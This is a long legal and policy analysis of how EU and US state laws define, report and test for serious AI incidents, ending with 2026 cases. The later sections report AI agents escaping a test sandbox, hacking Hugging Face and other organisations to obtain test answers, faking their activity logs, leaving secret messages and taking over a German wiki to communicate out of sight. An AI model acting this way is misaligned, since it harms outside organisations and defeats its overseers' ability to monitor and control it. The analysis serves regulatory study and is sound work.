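One objection is that companies will report almost anything. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users in the EU and one in 200 of them dies each year from any cause. Almost 700 users would die each day. Most of these deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot, but a cautious legal department might report any that followed a conversation about health.

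A weak report also creates work for the authority beyond reading it. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification and immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. A few hundred doubtful reports could keep a small authority from investigating an important one.

A death that follows a conversation with an AI is reportable only if the company suspects that the AI led to it. If someone asked a chatbot about hay fever and then died in a car crash, nobody would have grounds for that suspicion.

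Staged reporting makes the remaining weak reports easier to write and correct. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first. The Code requires the seven initial items only to the best of the company's knowledge, and a company that lacks some of the information records that it is missing. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies can also file fewer reports by combining similar incidents into one, if they meet the deadline for the first incident.

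The Code's principle that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing should make companies more willing to report before they are sure. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The principle could also add to over-reporting, since a company with less to fear from reporting has less reason to leave out doubtful cases.

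The Code is less clear about false alarms. It treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, which makes little sense if the investigation finds that the model played no part. The company could presumably explain this in its next update and stop reporting, but a simple way to withdraw a report would be useful, since companies are asked to report suspicions.

How much weak reports matter depends on why the authority collects them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists policy goal as one of seven dimensions in which reporting systems differ. An authority looking for early warnings can learn something from ten vague reports about the same model, even if none of them would support a fine. The EU's loose standard is easier to defend if the goal is early warning, provided the AI Office and national authorities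 have enough staff to notice the pattern.

The states are less likely to receive too many reports, because few events meet their definitions. But they have weaker rules for improving a poor first report. In New York, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so a hurried one written within 72 hours could remain the only one. The state's new office can change this, because the law lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

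## 2026: what each standard means for testing models

The laws that require developers to report harms also influence which dangers they look for before they release a model. In the state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk governs both reporting and testing. The EU bases testing of general-purpose models on a separate concept, systemic risk, so a company may have to report a harm in Europe that it never had to test for.

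### How the state laws shape testing

All three states require a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but none lists tests that the developer must run. Under the New York State Senate's text, the framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It can include them in the system card, the technical document that companies usually release with a model.

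California's framework duty already applies, New York's begins in January 2027, and Illinois's begins a year later, according to Morrison Foerster. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had such policies anyway.

The meaning of "materially contribute" affects where developers should set their thresholds. If saving five trained chemists a month of work on a gas weapon counts as a material contribution, a developer needs a threshold for models that speed up experts. If the contribution must be important, the developer could set its lowest threshold at models that let untrained people build a weapon they otherwise couldn't. Each developer decides which reading to use until a court or regulator interprets the phrase.

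The types of conduct listed in the definition call for different kinds of test. For help with weapons, evaluators can compare the model's advice with an expert's. For unsupervised cyberattacks, they can give an agent a goal and a practice network and see how far it gets alone. For evasion of control, they can check whether a model can hide its actions from monitoring software.

A developer that tested only for what the definition covers could skip testing for dangerous medical advice, political manipulation and help with cyberattacks that a person directs.

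No test directly measures whether a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. The developer has to connect test results to the legal threshold through a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm. For a gas attack, the developer might list finding a recipe, buying ingredients, making the gas and releasing it, then test which of these steps the model makes easier. Estimating how many more attackers would succeed, and how many people they would hurt, involves much more guesswork.

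### Comparing the model with other sources

The states' exclusion for public information gives developers a reason to study what people can do without the model. One way to do this is an uplift study, in which evaluators give the same task to two groups of volunteers with similar training. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second produce a workable plan, the model probably added something that the volunteers could not easily get elsewhere.

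Such a study doesn't settle whether the exclusion applies, because information in an obscure manual can count as public even if no volunteer found it. If both groups failed, the study would show little uplift, but not that the information was public.

Developers' comparisons fit the exclusion fairly well. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Both largely avoid comparing one chatbot with another, a comparison the exclusion doesn't allow. OpenAI's baseline is stricter than the law in one respect, because a laboratory method first published in 2025 counts as public under the exclusion but was not available in 2021.

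Google DeepMind does consider rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The exclusion does not support this argument, though Google could still use the argument to deny a material contribution. Its weakness is that every developer can make it. If five companies each released a model capable of helping with the same weapon, each could cite the other four as evidence that its own model added little risk.

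### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and people who use the model. The definition sets no casualty threshold and doesn't use the words "directly or indirectly leads to".

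Under the Code of Practice, signatories identify systemic risks in two ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). They compile their own list through a structured process, and they also start from risks that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must then set measurable thresholds for how much of each risk is acceptable and base release decisions on them. The state laws require a developer to follow its own framework, but they don't forbid releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable.

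The EU uses different concepts for testing and reporting, so a harm can fall under one duty but not the other. A single death after a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines can be a serious incident, but medical mistakes are not one of the Code's named risks. The provider would have to assess them as a systemic risk only if it identified them as one through its own process, perhaps because millions of people rely on the answers. Conversely, a signatory must assess whether its model could manipulate voters, even though successful manipulation might cause none of the harms that make an incident serious.

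The causal questions differ too. For weapons, the question under the Code is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. That covers everyone who might attempt an attack, whereas the but-for test in the Commission's draft guidance applies to one attack that happened. If a model halves the work of making a poison for thousands of people, the systemic risk may be large, even if the one person who uses the poison would have made it without the model.

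### How incidents lead to new tests

The Code does bring incidents back into testing, and for this purpose it counts near misses too. A recital in the European Commission's published version commits signatories to assessing systemic risks continuously. They must consider information about serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks. They must also explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why a model's risks are acceptable. If they have reasonable grounds to think that events have materially undermined that explanation, they must update the report. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds.

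Suppose a man tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, but the police arrest him before he buys anything. Nobody is hurt, so the provider has no serious incident to report. But if its justification for releasing the model relied on a filter meant to block such requests, it has to reconsider that justification and probably test the filter again. The AI Office could learn of the near miss from an updated Model Report, though later than it would from an incident report.

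OpenAI's framework gives a serious incident as an example of when it would update a Model Report, but doesn't mention near misses there. Google DeepMind includes information about any incident in the risk areas it tracks, whether or not the incident meets a legal definition, but says only that its assessments "may" change as a result.

Providers of high-risk systems follow a different procedure. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and Article 9 requires them to use that data to manage risks, which includes testing. After a near miss such as the heart attack that the dispatcher caught, the provider should look for similar errors in its data. It might then test the software on more callers who describe a heart attack in unusual words.

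After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds the fault therefore can't retrain the software before the authorities are told and leave investigators with the new version.

The state laws contain no comparable rule about testing after an incident. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and which events trigger an update to the framework, and the developer must review the framework every year. Whether an incident leads to new tests depends largely on what the developer has written in its framework.

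### What three developers have published

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published its own in May.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | "Materially contribute", plus EU risk categories | Its own terms, "severe" and "significant" harm | Risk categories that overlap with both regimes |
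| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control |
| Separate voluntary policy | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI wrote one framework for California's law and the EU Code, and uses the word "systemic" for the risks under both. Its definition uses California's terms "foreseeable and material" and "materially contribute", but gives the casualty threshold as more than 50 fatalities, while the state laws also count serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the states' threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure only as one example of severe harm.

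Its cyberattack tiers cover more than the states' clause on cyberattacks. The highest tier includes models that can attack well-defended targets without human intervention, a capability that fits the state definition. The middle tier also includes models that remove obstacles for small groups of human attackers. A test for that tier can therefore detect help that the states' clause does not cover.

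Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, but gives no casualty or dollar figures. It runs early warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to one of these levels. If the model reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, the company analyses the risk and plans a response. If the model reaches the critical level itself, Google must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before a general release.

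The 2026 version added lower levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, welcomes the addition but criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a chemical attack with 40 casualties would be severe or only significant, or how either word relates to the states' threshold of 50.

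Anthropic's framework seems to have moved towards the EU's categories. The December announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and by July 2026 the list also included harmful manipulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents the framework as part of Anthropic's response to California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. The voluntary policy of the same name separately covers risks such as AI automating its own development.

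One test programme can serve both regimes for most of these dangers. An evaluation of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen is relevant to both catastrophic and systemic risk, even if the company has to explain the result differently under each regime. METR (2025) drafted a template framework that combines the requirements of the Code and SB 53 in one document and marks the source of each. The GovAI reviewer also considers separate compliance frameworks unnecessary.

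Manipulation is the main exception, because the Code requires signatories to assess it but the states don't list it. OpenAI has no detailed risk tiers for manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, where the harm depends on how many accounts someone runs and whom they target. But OpenAI's approach is hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls for measurable thresholds for each identified risk. Google has a provisional capability level for manipulation that it can test against.

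### Outside evaluators, internal use and audits

Under the state laws, a developer's framework must address the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could arguably report that none were. The Code is stricter because it requires independent external evaluations unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search.

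The companies describe their own use of outside experts more loosely. OpenAI "may" ask them for input, and Google DeepMind involves them where "required or appropriate". Anthropic names organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has also been able to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

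State law also covers models that only the developer's staff use. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could cover unreleased models, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. But the words "any assessment" leave a gap, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Its framework must still describe how it assesses and manages these risks.

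OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. New York's text lists that danger as one example of the internal risks a framework must cover. The text would also cover the risk of an employee using an internal model without safeguards to plan a weapon, if the possible harm were large enough. Google DeepMind addresses insider risk directly and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now.

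Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they do what their frameworks require. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

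According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

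An audit of compliance won't necessarily reveal whether the tests are any good. If a developer promises in its framework to quiz a model on virology and does so, the auditor can confirm compliance even if the quiz is too easy to reveal much about the model's knowledge of pathogens. But the framework must also address thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that requirement seriously has to decide whether the thresholds would detect a model capable of materially contributing to a catastrophe. Auditors may therefore have to interpret "materially contribute" before any court does, although their reading wouldn't bind a judge.

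### Whether these duties discourage thorough testing

A company that tests thoroughly is more likely to find something it has to act on. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if the duty to report begins only when the company makes the assessment and the law sets no minimum requirements for it.

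The states' internal-use summaries fit this description closely. A developer that spends six months testing whether its internal model can escape control may have an alarming result to send to the state, while a competitor that runs one easy test can send a reassuring paragraph. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Thorough testing can also create evidence that a later disaster was foreseeable.

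Voluntary policies have produced similar pressure. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, finding a capability could require expensive safeguards or a delay. The state laws require less after a bad result, so they probably create a weaker incentive.

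Companies also have reasons not to skip tests. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protect reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that called its model safe after deliberately avoiding the obvious tests would have trouble claiming that protection. It would also be releasing a product without knowing how dangerous it was.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, which would make it harder for a company to avoid bad results by testing less. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that the company that looks hardest for problems doesn't attract all the attention. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require frontier developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power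 to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The Code already sets some minimum requirements for testing general-purpose models in the EU. It requires external evaluators in many cases and expects testers to put realistic effort into drawing out a model's abilities. A one-hour test without tools is weak evidence of what an agent could do for criminals who would give it hacking tools and let it run for days.

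Minimum testing requirements are hard to set because models improve quickly, and a test that is demanding in January may be too easy by December. If a statute named specific tests, developers could keep passing them long after the results had stopped being informative. A requirement about the quality of the assessment would stay useful longer, but it would need a regulator or auditor who could recognise a poor assessment.

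The law could also require every developer to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the developer can't rule this out. OpenAI has sometimes done so, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Developers would no longer benefit from skipping a test, because they would have to apply the stronger safeguards until they could show that the model didn't need them.

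## July to November 2026: the first incidents to try the laws

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could now apply their reporting rules to real events. The best known is the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but California officials considered it too minor to report.

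### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

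OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, seemingly without any human instruction. At least two models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

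The known damage was small. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, reports no theft of customer data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI said it learned of the breach only from Hugging Face's disclosure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents as early as May. Both accounts can be true, because the agents didn't reach Hugging Face until later. The May warning signs therefore wouldn't have started a reporting deadline for this breach, though they make it harder to call the breach unforeseeable.

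### Why California didn't require a report

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that none of those three applies. Nobody was injured, which rules out the categories for loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights. The damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised.

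Loss of control is the closest category, since OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have counted damage to money or property, and the cost of investigating and repairing Hugging Face's systems would probably have qualified. The final amendments removed that criterion ten months before the breach.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

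When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the models had deceived anyone. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available without trying to hide it. More evidence came in late August from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

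A false log entry is much better evidence of deception than a stolen answer, because its main use is to mislead whoever checks the log. The evidence is still mixed. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, draws on a conference talk by OpenAI staff to report that concealment was not the main problem. Some of the agents' written reasoning apparently acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate. But hundreds of agents took part, and the statute doesn't require all of them to be deceptive.

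The requirement that catastrophic risk materially increase is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat, and that a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is far from a mass-casualty event.

A regulator could reply that this category concerns what an event reveals about future danger, so the amount of damage isn't decisive. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the Hugging Face breach involved both. If agents can break into a company that supplies models to many others, a similar attack could plausibly do much more damage.

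California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Neither of them, as quoted by Mission Local, said which required element the hack lacked.

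The office's view carries some weight because the office receives the reports, but it wouldn't bind a court. Snow also spoke roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. If he considers the reporting duty, his office could be the first to explain in detail how the deception category works.

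Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible because that bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting without a user's request, even if no one was injured or deceived. The event would still have had to increase the risk of critical harm, but the increase didn't have to be "material".

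### Whether the law excludes safety tests

Some coverage gives a different reason for the result in California. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also says the reporting duty covers only events outside an evaluation.

The text's exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and applies only to the deception category. If a model escaped during a safety test and injured a technician, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control, whatever the test was for.

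In the deception category, "this behavior" means using deceptive techniques against the developer. To elicit it, testers might tell a model that its developer plans to delete it, then check whether the model lies about what it has done. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena consider it arguable that the exclusion doesn't apply, since OpenAI had apparently not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

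The model was supposed to get round the practice targets' controls. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safety filters off invites a model to get round controls of every kind. But that argument would exclude almost any demanding test of an agent, because an agent under pressure to succeed may always look for a way to cheat, and it would leave the words "designed to" with very little effect.

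So the exclusion probably didn't apply to the Hugging Face breach. If the law didn't cover the event, the more likely reasons are that nobody was hurt and that a materially increased catastrophic risk is hard to show.

### Why the breach was reportable in the EU

OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI cites the different outcomes in California and the EU as an example of weaknesses in current reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians concluded in October that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but the four harms in Article 3(49) only weakly support that conclusion.

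No one died or was seriously injured. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but nothing suggests that the breach irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The company could still use its servers after repairing them, so the damage to its property was probably not serious under the Commission's draft guidance.

Fundamental rights are a better candidate, because EU data protection law protects one of them. HSF Kramer explains that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether or not the attacker is human. If the agents had reached personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify a data protection authority. But a company with good security can still suffer a data breach, so a breach doesn't prove that anyone infringed an obligation. Under the Commission's draft, an infringement would also have to interfere with people's rights on a large scale to count.

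The Code of Practice fits much better. OpenAI has signed it, and the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks. The incident would probably still fit if that category were meant only for attacks on a developer, such as the theft of its model, because OpenAI's models had to get through OpenAI's own security before they could reach Hugging Face.

The Code gives a company five days from learning of its model's involvement to report such a breach. OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard of them. If that is right, and OpenAI first learned of the breach on 16 July, it met the deadline.

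Herbosch and Bastians also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Examples could include an identical breach by a developer that hasn't signed the Code, an agent that behaves alarmingly without breaking into anything, or an incident in which the only model involved is one that the company has never released.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models from its rules until a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

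Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

This argument is weak when applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol had already been released in Europe. The exemption covers only tests done before a model's release, so it shouldn't cover Sol's part in the breach.

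OpenAI could still argue that Sol's part made no difference. If the unreleased model would have broken into Hugging Face without Sol, Sol might not be a but-for cause of the breach. But the draft guidance asks whether the harm would have happened "in its concrete form", so OpenAI would have to show that the unreleased model would have caused the same breach alone. That would be difficult because so many agents shared information. Under a contribution test, Sol's part would count as long as it was large enough.

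The harder case is an escape that involves only an unreleased model. There are several arguments for applying the Act to it:

- The escape ends the exemption. An agent that attacks a real company is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that start operating in the real world.
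- The duties start before release. The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run.
- The Act's own explanation mentions development. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page requires a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".
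- Internal use can count as release. The Commission told MLex that it "might constitute market placement" and that it would decide case by case.

None of these is conclusive. "Testing in real-world conditions" sounds like a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out new software, rather than an accident. Recitals help interpret the articles but can't override them. "Development" might also refer to further work on a model already on sale.

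The lifecycle argument works best for a model that the company eventually releases. Suppose a model escapes in May, before the company has decided whether to release it. If the duty to report depends on whether the company releases the model in September, nobody can tell in May whether a report is due. If the duty applies regardless of release, it is hard to see what the exemption is for.

Another of the Act's recitals treats a company's own model as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system it offers to others. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model every day to run its public chatbot might well fall outside that exception, while one that only tests the model has a stronger case that the exception applies.

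Legal opinion is divided on whether the Act covers models that companies keep in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that these models fall outside it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty".

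The state laws don't have this problem, because they apply once a developer starts training a large enough model. California's law therefore applied to OpenAI's unreleased model, and the obstacle to requiring a report was the lack of harm. In the EU, an unreleased model may fall outside the law regardless of any harm it did.

### The wiki, RubyGems and Anthropic's tests

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for programmers and used it to pass messages to each other. They left about 18,000 messages on the site, which anyone can edit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers found it. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models behaved in ways the company didn't intend.

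The wiki takeover fits the EU definition badly. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checks the incident against Article 3(49) and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no known breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights and nothing close to serious property damage. The Code's breach category doesn't obviously apply either, because a site that is open to everyone can be accessed without breaking in.

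It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki takeover. Asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis took this to mean a report on the wiki, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) leaves open which incident the report covered. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki takeover.

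Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, which would explain the conflict, but this is a guess. The date of the report might have settled the matter, but the Commission declined to give it (Euronews, 2026).

The RubyGems incident is clearer on this point. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

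The known facts don't show that the AI Act required this missing report, though Soares says it did. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but Article 3(49) doesn't cover near misses, such as an attempt that does no damage. The Code requires a report when a model's involvement leads to a serious breach, so it would matter whether the agents got into anything they weren't supposed to.

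Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it reported only the gravest of its known incidents. That inference depends on Euractiv being right that OpenAI did not report the wiki takeover. If OpenAI did report it, it went further than Article 3(49) seems to require. Hennis suggests this could be because the Code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing makes doubtful cases less risky to report. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more.

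Anthropic's case is closer to the Hugging Face breach. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Meta then disclosed a similar breach. Irregular, the firm that ran Meta's test, attributed that breach to the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

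Anthropic has also signed the Code. Its models' unauthorised access to three organisations could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on what the models reached and whether the research exemption applies. The unsigned article suggests that Anthropic told the Commission about its incidents but doesn't say whether it filed a formal report. According to Mission Local, California's law didn't cover these incidents, the wiki takeover or Meta's breach.

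| Incident | One of the EU's four harms? | Serious breach under the Code? | Reportable in California? | Formal EU report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Only if agents gained improper access | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not | Unknown |

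New facts about deception could change the California column. For example, if the agents chose the wiki because OpenAI wasn't monitoring it, they may have been evading its oversight. But the event would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and 18,000 messages on an abandoned website are weaker evidence of that than a successful attack on a company.

### Why the causal words hardly mattered

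In the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's tests, the models carried out the attacks themselves. The OECD's monitor describes the malfunction at OpenAI as having "directly led to" the attack on Hugging Face, and a court would very likely agree. The models' contribution was just as clearly material. Swapping the two laws' causal wording would not have changed the result under California's law, because the obstacle there was the harm requirement.

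The same was true of most of the invented cases, but the real incidents are a skewed sample. Most came from companies' own training and testing, where agents act with little supervision and a breach leaves traces in somebody's computer logs. When a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor, there is no such evidence, and the company may never learn what happened to that person.

So we can learn almost nothing from these incidents about which harms are too remote to count as "indirectly" caused. The European Commission's examples of indirect causation all involve someone relying on an AI system's output, and nobody relied on the output of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

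Human mistakes, such as the fault in the test environment, played a part in some of the breaches. If the models could not have reached the internet without that fault, both the fault and the models' actions were necessary for the breach, and a developer couldn't avoid reporting by blaming its contractor. But "indirectly" was written for a different situation. In the Commission's examples, the human decision comes after the model acts, whereas here the mistake came before.

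The Hugging Face breach could have tested the meaning of "indirectly" if it had led to further harm. If the agents had left a hospital's confidential files exposed, and a criminal had found them a month later and used them to blackmail patients, the EU would have had to decide whether the criminal's choice broke the causal chain. California might still not have required a report, because blackmail by a human criminal isn't on its list of conduct and doesn't cause bodily injury by itself.

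"Materially contribute" is also untested. California's officials never had to decide how much the models contributed, because no harm of the required size had occurred. A form of "material" might have affected the result only in the deception category, where it describes an increase in risk rather than a contribution to harm.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach but before the public learned about the wiki and RubyGems. On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to MLex. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Soares lists the topics as protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release.

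In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, didn't name the companies but confirmed the same month that the requests to leading providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

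The Next Web notes that, now that formal requests have replaced voluntary documents, the Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the Act's main rules. The AI Office can therefore put pressure on a company without first proving that an incident was "serious". But a company that argues an unreleased model is outside the Act altogether may also dispute the Office's right to ask about it.

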